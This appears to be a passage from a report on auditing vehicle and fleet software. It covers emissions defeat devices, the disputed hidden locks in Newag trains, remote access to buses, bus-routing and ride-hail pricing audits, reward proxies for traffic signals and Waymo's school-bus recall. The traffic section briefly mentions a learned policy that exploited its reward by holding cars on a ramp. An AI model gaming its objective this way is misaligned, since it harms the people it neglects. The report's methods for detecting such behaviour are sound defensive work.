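Contag and colleagues wrote a program that searches engine software for pairs of time and distance curves and compares them with known tests. It analysed 924 versions of Volkswagen Group software and found a potential defeat device in 406 of them, 333 of which had at least one active curve check. The program took less than two minutes per version on average, at least a hundred times faster than a test on rollers.

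The code's checks also grew more elaborate over time. The earliest documentation they found, from 2005, had no profiles. Versions from 2007 checked the car's progress against five profiles, and later ones against seven and then ten. In December 2014, when California's regulator was already investigating Volkswagen, some newly released software also ruled out three of the ten profiles if someone turned the steering wheel more than 20° for over a second, which is unnecessary when a car is tested on rollers.

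Contag and colleagues found strong evidence that Bosch, which makes the control unit, had written the defeat device's code. According to UC San Diego, where some of the researchers worked, carmakers enabled the code by entering parameters. A carmaker could therefore truthfully say that it had not programmed a defeat device, and the supplier could say it had only provided an option. An operator has to ask both companies, and needs the settings as well as the code.

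The same researchers found a simpler device in the Fiat 500X. One of its exhaust filters traps nitrogen oxides and needs regular purging, which uses extra fuel. Bosch's documentation describes two purging schedules, one labelled for the official approval test and one for "real driving". The approval schedule could start a purge only within 1,600 seconds of the engine starting, and the European test at the time lasted 1,180 seconds.

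Fiat Chrysler had said that its diesels had no mechanism to detect a laboratory test. That may have been true, because a timer can outlast a test without detecting it. It is therefore better to ask a supplier whether any function changes with time since starting, distance, place, date or service history, and why, than to ask the narrower question of whether its vehicle recognises tests.

### The trains that would not leave the workshop

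In spring 2022 a Polish workshop called SPS finished overhauling a train for Lower Silesian Railways, but the train would not move. It was an Impuls train, made by the Polish company Newag, and SPS had won the contract to overhaul eleven of them, according to London Reconnections.

SPS then tried to tow a stranded Impuls with a working one, and the working train stopped as well, according to RAILTARGET. Another train stopped at a workshop in Szczecin. Newag attributed this to a "safety system", but BadCyber's *Dieselgate, but for trains* notes that the 20,000 pages of instructions did not mention one. SPS faced a contractual penalty of more than 2 million złoty (about €0.5 million). The railway sent the trains back to Newag, which got them running for an additional payment, according to Rollingstock World's *Newaggate*.

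SPS then hired members of Dragon Sector, a group of Polish security researchers, who spent two months analysing the trains' software. They say they found code that stopped trains under several conditions, which differed between trains:

- the train had stood for a certain number of days at particular locations, which matched the premises of independent workshops;
- it had been out of service for too long;
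- a set date had arrived;
- it had travelled a million kilometres.

Bankier.pl's *Śledczy w siedzibie Newagu. Awarie Impulsów pod lupą prokuratury* reports that pressing a combination of buttons in the cab and on the on-board screen released a locked train. One train contained a device that could have allowed remote communication. Only six of the 30 trains that Dragon Sector examined had no hidden locks.

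These conditions would explain why an expert mechanic could find nothing wrong. They would also make the workshop look incompetent to the railway, which would have good reason to give the next contract to Newag.

### Newag's denial and the court cases

Newag denies all of this. Its spokesman told Gazeta Krakowska's *Prokuratura prowadzi postępowanie przygotowawcze w sprawie Newagu. Chodzi usterki pociągów* that its software was clean and that a competitor was running an illegal smear campaign. The company says it had reported unauthorised interference with train software from 2022 onwards, according to Radio Kraków's *Afera wokół firmy Newag nie cichnie*. It also demanded that the repaired trains leave service, saying hackers had made them unsafe, a claim that 404 Media's *Polish hackers repaired trains the manufacturer artificially bricked* describes as unsubstantiated.

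Newag's white paper, *Biala ksiega chronologia* (2025), argues that the company had no motive because maintenance is only about 5% of its business and its reputation depends on reliable trains. This argument has some weight, but 5% of a train manufacturer's business can still be worth competing for. In January 2026 Newag was a party in a case before Poland's appeal chamber for public procurement (KIO, 2026) about a tender to overhaul Impuls trains for another railway.

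If Dragon Sector's account of the code is right, somebody who knew where Newag's competitors worked put similar locks into most of the trains the group examined. That suggests the manufacturer was responsible more than an outside hacker, but it doesn't identify who wrote or approved the code. Dated copies of the software from delivery and from each service would help settle the matter, because a later intruder can't have added a lock that was already there at delivery.

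Whether the hackers tampered with the trains also matters to Newag's counter-claim. According to an article on mjd.id.au (2024), Newag admits in its lawsuit that the hackers did not modify the software in the on-board controllers. If so, it is hard to see how their work could have made the trains unsafe.

Prosecutors in Kraków took over two investigations, one following a report by Poland's Internal Security Agency in October 2023 and the other following a complaint by Newag, which says it is the victim. The National Prosecutor told parliament that the investigation concerned the deception of users of several dozen Newag trains, who lost money as a result (Prokurator Krajowy, 2024). Investigators searched Newag's offices in February 2024. The competition authority also opened an inquiry.

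Newag has sued SPS and members of Dragon Sector in two courts. Spider's Web's *Polski producent pociągów pozywa hakerów. Firma ma tupet po tym co robiła* (2026) puts the Warsaw claim, for copyright infringement and unfair competition, at over 6.4 million złoty, and the Gdańsk claim, mainly for damage to Newag's reputation, at over 5.1 million. As of March 2026, neither court had settled the dispute, and Newag still denied programming its trains to punish owners for using other workshops. Whatever the outcome, researchers who agree to inspect a manufacturer's software now know they may have to defend themselves in court for years.

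### A bus that its manufacturer can reach

In 2025, Ruter, the public transport authority for the Oslo region, tested two buses in an isolated environment to find out who could access its electric buses remotely. One was a new bus from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong, and the other was an older one from the Dutch manufacturer VDL.

Ruter reported that Yutong had remote access to its bus for software updates and diagnostics, and could reach the battery and power-supply controls through the mobile network. In theory, Yutong could therefore stop the bus or make it unusable. The VDL bus could not receive updates over the air. Ruter also found that it could disconnect the Yutong bus from the network fairly easily, and that the bus's cameras were not connected to the internet.

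Yutong replied that it complies with the laws of the countries where its buses run. It said it stores data from European buses encrypted in Frankfurt, uses the data only for maintenance and improvement, and lets nobody see them without the customer's permission. These measures cover outgoing information but don't address Ruter's main concern, which was commands and updates sent to the bus.

Ruter had found a capability, but it did not report that Yutong had ever stopped a bus or that the software contained an instruction to do so. Manufacturers have good reasons for remote access, such as correcting a fault in a thousand vehicles overnight. A checker should decide which of the following claims the evidence supports.

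| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The manufacturer could stop the vehicle | A working connection that reaches a system needed for driving |
| The software contains a function for stopping it | Code, settings or a repeatable test |
| The function has stopped a vehicle | Logs showing that the condition or command came before the stop, and no fault that explains it |
| Someone intended this to benefit another party | Design documents, messages, testimony, or a condition that makes sense only for that purpose |

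Volkswagen's case reached the last row. In Newag's case, Dragon Sector claims to have evidence for the second and third rows, and the parties dispute the fourth. Ruter's test supports only the first row, but that is still enough reason to act. Ruter announced stricter security requirements for future purchases and work on ways to inspect updates before they reach its buses.

A driverless taxi is harder to disconnect than a bus with a driver, because it may depend on its connection for remote assistance. Its operator can still separate remote assistance from control of the software and battery, so that a person giving advice about a blocked road cannot change the software or disable the battery.

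### Why random tests miss hidden triggers

Suppose a hidden function is active in 1% of the conditions a vehicle encounters, and a tester runs 100 independent tests under randomly chosen conditions. Each test has a 99% chance of missing it, so the chance that all 100 miss it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

| Share of conditions with the trigger | Chance that 100 tests miss it | Tests needed for a 95% chance of finding it |
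|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.003% | 29 |
| 1% | 37% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 2,995 |
| Only in a place the tester never visits | 100% | No number is enough |

The last row is the most important, because whoever designs a trigger can choose a condition that testers are unlikely to create. Several Impuls trains reportedly failed to start after 21 November 2022. A train with a lock set for that date would pass every test before then unless somebody changed its clock.

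Tests are also rarely independent. A hundred drives on one track in one week cover many traffic situations but only one place and a narrow range of dates, so they amount to a single test for a trigger that depends on location.

Testing one vehicle from a fleet has a similar weakness. Six of the 30 trains that Dragon Sector examined had no locks, so an operator who tested one at random would have had a 20% chance of picking one of those six. If the operator had tested two, the chance that neither had a lock would have been about 3%.

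### Choosing the conditions

A tester does much better by listing what the software can sense and asking who would gain if it reacted to each input. For example, the manufacturer gains when independent repairs fail, so signs that the vehicle is in an independent workshop belong near the top of the list. Documented cases suggest which inputs to start with.

| Input | Where it has been used | How to vary it |
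|---|---|---|
| Time since starting | Fiat 500X | Continue the test for an hour |
| Distance against time | Volkswagen | Add a long stop to the standard test |
| Steering angle | Volkswagen | Turn the wheel on the rollers |
| Air conditioning | General Motors | Repeat the test with it on |
| Location | Newag trains, according to Dragon Sector | Park a vehicle at an independent workshop |
| Date | Newag trains, according to Dragon Sector | Set the clock forward on a test bench |
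| Total distance | Newag trains, according to Dragon Sector | Change the stored distance on a test bench |

The tester should compare pairs of runs that differ in one condition, and repeat each pair. ICCT's *VW defeat devices* describes a similar seven-step method for finding suspicious changes in emission controls through vehicle tests alone. In 2015 the EPA told manufacturers it was adding tests designed to find defeat devices, according to Fleet Maintenance's *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen*.

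Changing one condition at a time can miss hidden functions. Volkswagen's software stayed in test mode as long as any profile still matched, and only three of the ten profiles in the December 2014 version included the steering check. If a test also matched one of the other seven, turning the wheel would not have ended test mode, and the tester would have had to change the distance driven as well.

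Some tests have to take place in ordinary service, without notice to the supplier. For an automated taxi, the operator could repeat a scenario from an official test on a public street, without telling the supplier which street. If the car leaves a dummy cyclist 1.5 metres on the proving ground and a real one 1 metre in town, the difference needs an explanation. The street may be narrower, or the software could have recognised the proving ground from its coordinates or the dummy from its appearance. Such recognition could arise unintentionally if the developer trained the driving model heavily on official test scenes.

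An operator can also compare workshops. Suppose it sends eight similar trains for the same overhaul, four to the manufacturer and four to an independent workshop, and only the independent workshop's four fail to restart. If the choice of workshop made no difference, all four failures would fall in that group only once in 70 times. The choice evidently matters, but the cause could be poor work. To check, the operator can park another train at the independent workshop for the same number of days without letting anybody touch it. If that train also fails to start, the mechanics' work is not the cause.

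A test bench saves a lot of time, because engineers can connect the vehicle's computer to simulated sensors and feed it any date or position. Trying every day of the next ten years, at one minute each, takes about 61 hours. But if the trigger needs both a date and a distance, and the engineers try 300 distances for each day, the test takes about two years. Testing alone can't cover such combinations, so engineers have good reason to read the code too.

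### Reading the code and checking updates

An inspector with the source code can search for hard-coded dates, coordinates and distances, and for every place where the software reads the clock or the satellite position. Each of these needs a documented purpose. A speed limit near a school is an obvious reason to store coordinates, but it would be hard to explain a list that matches the locations of competitors' workshops.

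Specialists can analyse the program installed in the vehicle without the source code, as Contag and colleagues did. The team relied on technical documents that car-tuning enthusiasts had shared online. They checked important parts against the software but could not be completely certain that the documents were authentic. An operator can avoid this problem by getting the documents from the supplier.

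Automatic searches mainly find the kinds of device they were designed to detect. The program that found Volkswagen's curves in hundreds of versions was not designed to find Fiat's timer, which the researchers identified by hand. A clean result therefore rules out only the kinds of device that the search covers.

Trained networks are harder to inspect. If a network had learned to react to a particular shopfront, that reaction would be spread across millions of numbers, with no coordinate for an inspector to read. The developer can narrow the search by withholding inputs that the network doesn't need. If the driving network receives no date, service history or absolute position, a lock that depends on these has to be in the ordinary code around the network, where an inspector can read it. The network could still react to triggers that appear in the camera images.

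Inspection is useful only if the inspected software is the software in the vehicle. The inspector should record a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the whole file, and compare it with the hash of the installed version. The settings need their own hash, since they turned on the hidden function in Volkswagen's cars. Every update requires a new comparison, concentrating on the parts that changed, and the operator should keep the old version in case of a dispute.

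### Connections, logs and the right to repair

The operator also needs an inventory of every route into the vehicle: SIM cards, Wi-Fi, Bluetooth, diagnostic sockets and any device a supplier has added. For each route, the inventory should record who has access, which systems they can reach, and whether they can only read data or can also change software and send commands. The operator can then close each route in turn and see what stops working. It should also inspect the hardware, because a supplier's list may omit a device, and searching the code alone could not have revealed the one Dragon Sector found.

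Most of this depends on the operator's rights under its contract, which could require the supplier to:

- disclose every function that can stop or restrict the vehicle, with its conditions and the way to release it;
- give the operator complete logs, including remote commands and software changes, in a form that it can read without the supplier;
- provide a copy of each software version and its settings, or deposit them with an independent party;
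- announce updates in advance and let the operator delay those that are not urgent;
- supply independent workshops with the manuals, tools and codes they need;
- allow the operator to hire outside analysts, and agree not to sue them for work within the contract.

Some of these rights may exist without a contract. The EU's highest court has accepted analysis of software for purposes such as correcting errors, according to Spider's Web. The Newag lawsuits are partly about the limits of such analysis, so an operator would be unwise to rely on the general law alone.

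Suppliers can reasonably object that full disclosure helps thieves and attackers, and that a badly repaired vehicle may be dangerous. The operator can meet much of the first concern by having inspectors read the code at the supplier's premises, under a duty of confidentiality. The second concern can justify programming a vehicle not to run after a failed brake check, whoever did the repair, as long as the vehicle reports the fault and the operator can see which measurement failed. The same lockout would be suspect if the brakes passed every measurement and the vehicle started normally once somebody moved it to the manufacturer's yard.

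## Checking systems that route, price and schedule whole fleets

A program that plans for hundreds of vehicles can do serious harm even if every vehicle drives well and nobody has hidden anything in the code. It may leave children at a bus stop, cut drivers' pay or hold side-street traffic at a red light for too long. Operators usually judge such programs by totals and averages, which can improve while some people fare much worse. A checker therefore has to find out who is worse off under a plan, as well as what the program optimises.

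### Fewer buses in Jefferson County

Jefferson County Public Schools, the district that includes Louisville, Kentucky, had about 93,000 students and too few bus drivers. In 2021 it hired AlphaRoute, a company that computes bus routes and school start times together. If schools start at different times, one bus can serve several of them each morning. The district began using the new routes on 9 August 2023, the first day of term. The last child got home at 10 pm that night, and the district cancelled classes for more than a week, according to Government Technology.

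The district then commissioned an investigation. Prismatic Services' *An Assessment of the Transportation Program and the Transportation Activities* reproduces the form on which the district stated its objective and constraints for AlphaRoute, with AlphaRoute's notes. The district's main objective was to "increase overall efficiency in order to improve student experience", for example through later starts for older students, less crowded buses and shorter rides. AlphaRoute's note on this objective lists "reduce bus count" first, then start times, but omits crowding and ride length.

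The district did want fewer buses, because it couldn't find enough drivers, but the final schedule did badly on its other aims. Of the 62 middle and high schools, 28 still started before 8:30, earlier than the American Academy of Pediatrics recommends for teenagers.

AlphaRoute also noted tighter time allowances than the district had suggested.

| Allowance | District's answer | AlphaRoute's note |
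|---|---|---|
| Time per stop | "60?" seconds | 30 seconds |
| Extra time per student boarding | "10?" seconds | 5 seconds |
| Wait at a school before the next run | Probably 5–10 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Arrival before the opening bell | "15–20?" minutes | 5 minutes |
| Longest ride | 60 minutes was the target, since extended | 70 minutes, or 90 for magnet schools |

(Magnet schools offer special programmes and draw students from the whole district.) The district wrote the question marks, which suggest that whoever filled in the form was guessing.

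If a bus makes 12 stops and picks up 50 students, the district's figures allow 60 seconds per stop and 10 seconds per student, or about 20 minutes in total. AlphaRoute's figures allow about 10 minutes. Over three such runs, AlphaRoute's plan leaves half an hour less for boarding. But AlphaRoute also planned for fewer middle and high school students per bus, which made it harder to save buses.

The district had ended the previous school year with 731 routes. AlphaRoute's July plan used 567 buses, a cut of 22%, although staff expected a new school-choice policy to require at least 100 extra routes.

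### Why one late bus makes the next one late

Most drivers were used to two runs each morning and two each afternoon. In January 2024, 69% of the buses had at least three morning runs and 97% had at least three afternoon runs.

If each run has a 20% chance of being late, a driver with three runs has a 49% chance (1 − 0.8³) of at least one late run. With two runs, the chance is 36%.

This calculation treats the runs as independent, but a bus that finishes one run late usually starts the next one late. If it never catches up, 20% of buses reach their first school late, 36% their second and 49% their third. A planner can prevent this by leaving spare time (slack) between runs, but that takes more buses, so a program that minimises the number of buses will remove any slack that its constraints don't require.

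In GPS records from 9 August, 45% of buses with a recorded arrival were late at schools starting at 7:40, 74% at schools starting at 8:40 and 82% at schools starting at 9:40. If each run had an independent 45% chance of going wrong and no bus caught up, we would expect 45%, 70% and 83%. The close match is partly luck, because not every bus served all three start times and later runs met different traffic. The records also have gaps, and the district had not set up the GPS software properly, so some of the recorded late arrivals may be errors.

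In the afternoon, 57% of buses arrived after the dismissal bell, 16% of them more than 45 minutes after it. Some of this lateness was planned, because the constraints allowed a bus to arrive up to 40 minutes after dismissal. District staff told Prismatic Services that they had meant this allowance for exceptional cases, but AlphaRoute's drafts treated it as generally acceptable.

### The plan, its inputs and its managers

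AlphaRoute blamed the failure partly on about 5,000 stops that the district had added without properly adjusting the bus times, according to WHAS11. The district's superintendent, Marty Pollio, also said officials had added stops without allowing for the extra time (Education Week, 2023).

Prismatic Services replied that staff had to add many of these stops because AlphaRoute's plan had left students out. It estimated that 3,000 were for students whom the district had allowed to stay at their old schools, 1,250 for students with only a morning or an afternoon stop, 200 for two schools that the plan had mostly missed, and 568 for other faults. These estimates total 5,018, close to the actual increase of 5,026. The close match is only limited support for the estimates, because neither AlphaRoute nor the district could explain how many stops staff had added for each reason.

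AlphaRoute's chief executive, John Hanlon, told Louisville Public Media (2024) that the claim about the two schools was "100% untrue" and that fewer than 100 students had lacked a morning or afternoon stop. He also accused the auditors of a conflict of interest because they advise other districts on bus routes. The auditors replied that they do not sell algorithms or routing software.

The added stops probably don't explain most of the delay. About 2,500 of them were in the morning, or between four and five per bus. At a minute each, they would add less than five minutes to a bus's whole morning, plus any detours. If the district's guesses about boarding were roughly right, the tighter allowances delayed a bus with three runs by about half an hour. The added stops could still have badly delayed particular routes if many of them were assigned to the same few buses.

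The parties also disagree about why the routes came so late. AlphaRoute says it delivered a complete plan in early May, and that the district then asked for a new one and sent the data for it in mid-June. In Louisville Public Media's *JCPS busing contractor disputes audit findings in report sent to school board* (2024), the lead auditor, Tatia Prieto, replies that the May files were incomplete and meant only for checking stop locations. Either way, staff received the final routes in July and had only a few weeks to check them.

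The district's managers could have prevented much of the harm. They kept the transport department out of most of the planning and gave AlphaRoute a list of students entitled to a bus, without an estimate of how many would ride. About 62,700 students were eligible, but drivers counted only about 51,100 on morning buses in December 2023 (some families may have given up on the buses by then). Several days before term, managers had a list of more than 70 schools where they expected buses to be 20 to 30 minutes late. When one school's staff pointed out that its buses would arrive over an hour after dismissal, the central office essentially told them to wait and see.

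The program seems to have done what its users asked, which was to use fewer buses. The lateness came mostly from a narrow objective and optimistic time allowances, and AlphaRoute and the district share the blame for both. Responsibility for the missing students is still in dispute. The district decided to go ahead with a plan that already showed late buses. Its leaders later agreed with nearly all of the auditors' recommendations, though not with how the lead auditor had presented them, according to Louisville Public Media's *Pollio, top JCPS staff send board a formal response to transportation audit* (2024).

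### Uber's share of the fare

The bus planners listed their constraints on a form, but Uber's drivers can't see what its pricing program optimises. Independent auditors therefore have to work from the prices and pay the program produces. Earlier audits, mostly done from outside the company's systems, examined surge pricing in American cities and fare differences between neighbourhoods.

*Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025), a study led from Oxford, used Uber's own records of more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. With the help of Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit organisation, 258 UK drivers used their legal right to a copy of the data Uber held about them and shared it with the researchers. The records had no number linking payments to trips, so the researchers matched them by time.

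Uber used to set fares by time and distance and keep a fixed share, first 20% and later 25%. In February 2023 it began introducing dynamic pricing in London. The passenger's fare and the driver's pay now vary separately, depending on place, time, the risk of cancellation and factors that Uber hasn't disclosed. Uber's median share rose from 25% to 29%. On some trips it kept more than half the fare, and on others it paid the driver more than the passenger had paid.

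Responding to press reports of shares as high as 47%, an Uber spokesman said the company's share has "remained stable for many years" and that the reported figures do not hold when averaged over a week. The study partly supports him, since the mean share across trips stayed at 25%. But Uber now takes a larger share of expensive trips, which the mean does not show.

| Trip | Uber's cut at a fixed 25% | Uber's cut at a varying share |
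|---|---|---|
| £10 fare | £2.50 | £1 (10%) |
| £40 fare | £10 | £16 (40%) |
| Both | £12.50 | £17 |

If Uber keeps 10% of a $10 fare and 40% of a $40 fare, its average share per trip is 25%, but it keeps 34% of the money. An auditor who wants to know where the money goes should divide Uber's total income from the trips by total fares, and also compare its share of cheap and expensive fares.

Binns and colleagues estimate that the amount left for Uber after paying the driver rose by 38%, from £8.47 for each hour a driver spent on trips between 2020 and early 2022 to £11.70 between March 2023 and October 2024. This isn't profit, because Uber has other costs. Part of the increase may be inflation, since British prices rose steeply between the two periods.

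Drivers' hourly pay depends on which hours are counted. Uber counts the time spent driving to a passenger and carrying one. An employment tribunal also counted the time a driver spends logged in and waiting for a job. In the year after dynamic pricing began, inflation-adjusted hourly pay fell by 3% on Uber's definition and by 14% on the tribunal's. It fell further on the tribunal's definition because drivers waited longer, and Uber doesn't pay for waiting. Of the 114 drivers with records for both the year before and the year after, 93 earned less per hour and 21 earned more.

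### What the pricing system favours

These results are consistent with a system that raises Uber's income per hour of driving. But as with a single car, the same behaviour can fit several objectives. Uber might be using expensive trips to subsidise cheap ones, so that drivers accept short journeys and passengers don't have to wait. The trips on which Uber lost money also fit that explanation.

Other changes could also have lowered drivers' pay. Drivers told the researchers that many new drivers had joined, which would mean longer waits whatever the pricing formula. Passenger demand and traffic changed too. Binns and colleagues say they can attribute the variation in Uber's share to dynamic pricing, but can't isolate its effect on pay and waiting. Their sample is small compared with about 100,000 Uber drivers in the UK, and drivers with a grievance may have been more likely to take part. They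 also have no usable figures for Uber's share in the year before dynamic pricing, because the meaning of the fare field in the records changed in February 2022.

The size of Uber's share also depends on how it is defined. If a £20 trip pays the driver £14 and Uber gives the passenger a £3 discount, the researchers count £6 as Uber's share, while Uber counts £3. The researchers argue that the full fare is Uber's real valuation of the trip and that Uber chose to give the discount. Uber's method is closer to the cash it receives. An auditor should report the share under both definitions.

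The evidence that pay became unpredictable is weaker. The researchers trained a statistical model on one year's trips and used it to predict pay in the next. They measured its accuracy with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that always guesses the average. A model trained on 2021 scored 0.84 on 2022, but one trained on 2022 scored −54 on 2023. However, a model trained on 2017 scored 0.79 on 2023, so something other than the new prices probably contributed to the −54 score, perhaps the changes in Uber's records. By 2024 a model trained on the previous year scored 0.89, so drivers could in principle have learned the new pattern.

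An auditor with access to the pricing system could test the rival explanations by requesting prices for the same trip while changing one input at a time, such as the number of free drivers nearby. If Uber's share falls when drivers are scarce, the system may be trading margin for shorter waits. If the share depends mainly on how much passengers will pay, the pursuit of a higher margin is the better explanation. She should also ask for the implemented objective and the results of any experiments Uber ran before the change.

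### Waiting on a side street

Traffic lights show how a planner can neglect a small group even when its objective is public and sounds reasonable. In learned signal control, a policy chooses which road gets a green light and training rewards it for the result. *A Survey on Traffic Signal Control Methods* (2019) explains that the real goal is to minimise everybody's travel time, which is hard to use as a reward directly. Researchers use proxies instead:

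- queue length, the number of vehicles waiting, with a minus sign;
- delay, the time that vehicles have spent waiting, with a minus sign, or the change in it;
- throughput, the number of vehicles that pass through;
- pressure, the difference between the number of vehicles on the way into the junction and on the way out, with a minus sign.

Suppose a main road has a steady queue of 20 cars at rush hour. Ten cars arrive and ten pass in every 10 seconds of green, so each driver waits about 20 seconds. One car is waiting on a side street. This example ignores the time lost when the lights change.

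| Reward | Gain from 10 seconds of green on the main road | Gain from giving it to the side street | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throughput | 10 cars pass | 1 car passes | The side street waits until the rush ends |
| Queue length | 10 cars leave the queue | 1 car leaves | The same |
| Pressure, with clear roads beyond | 10 cars leave the queue | 1 car leaves | The same |
| Delay | About 200 seconds of waiting removed | The driver's own wait removed | The side street gets a green light after about 200 seconds |

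The delay reward helps the driver on the side street because her wait counts for more as it gets longer. Pressure can be even worse for her than the table shows. If one car is standing on the road she wants to enter, the difference is 1 − 1 = 0, and her wait doesn't lower the reward.

Leaving her at the red light also gives a lower average wait. If she waits an hour while 3,600 main-road drivers wait 20 seconds each, the average is 21 seconds. If she gets 10 seconds of green at the start, ten more cars join the main queue and everyone behind them waits about 30 seconds, which raises the average to about 30 seconds. The highway policy that parked cars on a ramp exploited a similar imbalance in numbers. An operator who finds an hour's wait unacceptable has to set a limit, such as a maximum time at red, and accept more delay on the main road.

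Simulations show that the choice of proxy matters for ordinary traffic too. *Assessment of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning Traffic Signal Control* (2020) compared rewards at one junction. With queue length as the reward, vehicles waited an average of 7 seconds in light traffic and 16 in heavy traffic. With throughput, they waited 28 and 56 seconds. One likely reason is that in light traffic every car gets through eventually, so a policy can make cars wait and still earn almost the same reward. Rewarding average speed gave the best results.

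Rewards based on the change in delay were among the worst, although seven earlier studies had used them. *Using a Deep Reinforcement Learning Agent for Traffic Signal Control* (2016), for instance, rewarded its policy whenever total delay fell between two actions. Over a whole day these changes cancel, as the added rewards do in potential-based shaping. If a junction is empty at the start and end of the day, the rewards sum to zero, however long people waited in between. Discounting future rewards restores some preference for short waits, but that preference may be weak.

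Researchers disagree about whether pressure or queue length works better for controlling traffic signals. Earlier studies favoured pressure, but *Leveraging Queue Length and Attention Mechanisms for Enhanced Traffic Signal Control Optimization* (2022) found that queue length did slightly better with one kind of policy and much better with another. Queue length is also easier to measure, since pressure requires information about neighbouring roads.

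All these rewards depend on which road users they count. *Assessment of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Modal Urban Traffic Control* (2020) adds waiting pedestrians to the queue, so ten people at a crossing count as much as ten vehicles. A reward that counts only vehicles ignores pedestrians and weights a bus with 50 passengers the same as a car with one.

### Testing a plan before it goes live

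The first test is to run the system on data from past days. A school district can test proposed routes against recorded traffic speeds and measured boarding times, including wet days and the first week of term. If nobody has measured boarding times, a few drivers with stopwatches can do so in a week. A ride-hailing company can price last month's trips with both the old and new formulas. A city can feed recorded arrivals into a simulated junction.

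A replay can't show how people will react. Drivers may refuse badly paid trips, and parents may start driving their children to school, so the natural next step is a small trial. Jefferson County had planned to change start times at a few schools in August 2022, but dropped that plan and changed everything at once a year later.

The second test is to make the inputs worse and see when the plan fails. The checker might increase boarding times by 10%, then 20%, then 50%, and record how many buses arrive late. If a 10% increase makes a third of them late, the plan has too little slack. The checker should test staffing the same way. In late 2022, Jefferson County's staff expected to start the next school year with about 550 drivers. A plan with 567 buses would leave about 17 without a driver even with no absences, and about 45 with 5% of drivers absent. The checker should also combine problems,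 because bad weather slows traffic and keeps drivers at home on the same day.

The third test is to report results for each group as well as on average. For school buses, the groups could be schools, start times, neighbourhoods and students with disabilities. For each group, the operator needs the typical ride time and delay, the worst 5% of each, and the number of students with no service. In January 2023, AlphaRoute told the district that a plan with about 570 buses would mean longer walks and longer rides, but didn't say how many students this would affect or by how much, so nobody could judge whether the saving was worth it.

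When a checker compares many groups, some will look bad by chance. If each of 20 groups has a 5% chance of an unusually bad day, at least one group will have such a day 64% of the time. The checker should therefore replay many days and look for groups that repeatedly do badly. Small groups need particular care, because a serious failure for 30 students with wheelchairs barely changes an average over 60,000 students.

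The last test is to compare the plan with a simple baseline, such as last year's routes, a fixed commission or a traffic light on a timer. Prismatic Services sketched a baseline for Jefferson County's school buses. With one start time each for elementary, middle and high schools, 500 buses could carry every student who needed transport, with no more than 60 on a bus. This calculation covers only the number of seats, and some runs would take too long. But the actual schedule had three main start times and six minor ones, and the minor ones let only 17 buses serve four or more start times in a morning.

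A baseline should also include quantities that the optimiser wasn't minimising. AlphaRoute gave most buses different routes in the morning and afternoon, partly to reduce mileage. Yet the district's buses travelled 45% further in December 2023 than in December 2022, although both months had the same number of school days. Extra students may explain some of this, but the auditors thought the new pattern of routes was a bigger factor. The plan would have looked like a saving in a report that showed only the number of buses.

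## Checking every software release on the road

Every check described so far applies to one version of the software, and developers keep releasing new ones. A change to one part can alter what a vehicle does in situations the engineers hadn't considered. Waymo's school-bus recall is a well-documented example because the company had to explain the fault in a public filing, cameras on the buses recorded the cars, and two federal agencies investigated.

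### How an update sent cars past school buses

American drivers have to stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm, a sign that swings out from the side of the bus. They must wait until the bus driver switches the signals off, because children may be crossing.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes a feature that keeps the company's cars from getting in the way of priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. The goal is reasonable, because a car standing where a bus needs to pull out should move.

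On 20 August 2025 Waymo released software that changed how its cars predict what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it might be blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the way while the stop arm was still out. According to Waymo, the older prediction feature had never caused this.

| Date | Event |
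|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Waymo releases the software |
| Mid-September | The release reaches the fleet widely |
| 22 September | First known case: a car slows to 5 mph for a bus, then drives on |
| 25 September to 14 November | Waymo receives 12 citations that it attributes to this behaviour |
| October | Engineers investigate a rise in such cases and find the cause |
| 30 October | A safety committee approves a hotfix, an urgent update outside the normal schedule |
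| 5 to 17 November | Waymo installs the hotfix in stages |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall, covering 3,067 vehicles |

The August release apparently didn't change the priority between waiting for a bus and making way for it. Making way had probably always ranked above waiting, but the order had no effect until cars began to calculate that they were in the way. In a ranked list of rules, this would be two rules in the wrong order that had never applied at the same time. An engineer who reviewed only the changed part would have checked whether the predictions had become more accurate, and on average they may have.

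The hotfix changed the software so that it "does not prioritize moving to avoid impeding vehicles" over remaining stopped for a bus with active signals. This is a better repair than correcting the predictions alone, because a later prediction error should no longer send a car past a bus. Waymo also included other improvements to behaviour around school buses but didn't describe them, so outsiders can't tell how much each change contributed.

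The bystander's question at the start was whether such a car failed to recognise the bus, couldn't stop or chose to go. In these cases, the car had recognised the bus and was stopping or had stopped, but it went on because of a mistaken prediction combined with a wrong priority. Tesla's rolling stops were different because the cars did what their designers had specified.

No car hit anyone, and Waymo pointed out that the sensors for detecting pedestrians kept working while its cars passed the buses. That lowers the risk, but the law makes drivers wait because a child can run out from behind a bus too late for anyone to stop.

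### More passes than the recall explains

Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter from the Texas school district, lists 19 illegal passes between the start of the school year and 20 November. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) counts six more in Atlanta since May. The total of 25 is about twice the 12 citations Waymo attributed to the August release. Some passes never led to a citation. Atlanta's count also starts three months before the release, so a few of its cases may have had another cause.

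Austin's lawyers complained that five of the passes came after Waymo assured the district, in a letter of 5 November, that updates were in place. Waymo began installing the hotfix that day and finished twelve days later, so some of those cars may still have had the old software, which weakens the five passes as evidence against the hotfix. A checker has to sort incidents by the software version installed in each car rather than by date alone.

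Old software can't explain the later passes. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* lists passes on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, which brought the district's total to 24. The Independent's *Waymo cars are still breaking the law in Austin* reports that on 19 December a car slowed but did not fully stop as an adult and a child crossed in front of it. That looks much like the first known case, in September, even though the hotfix should have removed the cause of that one.

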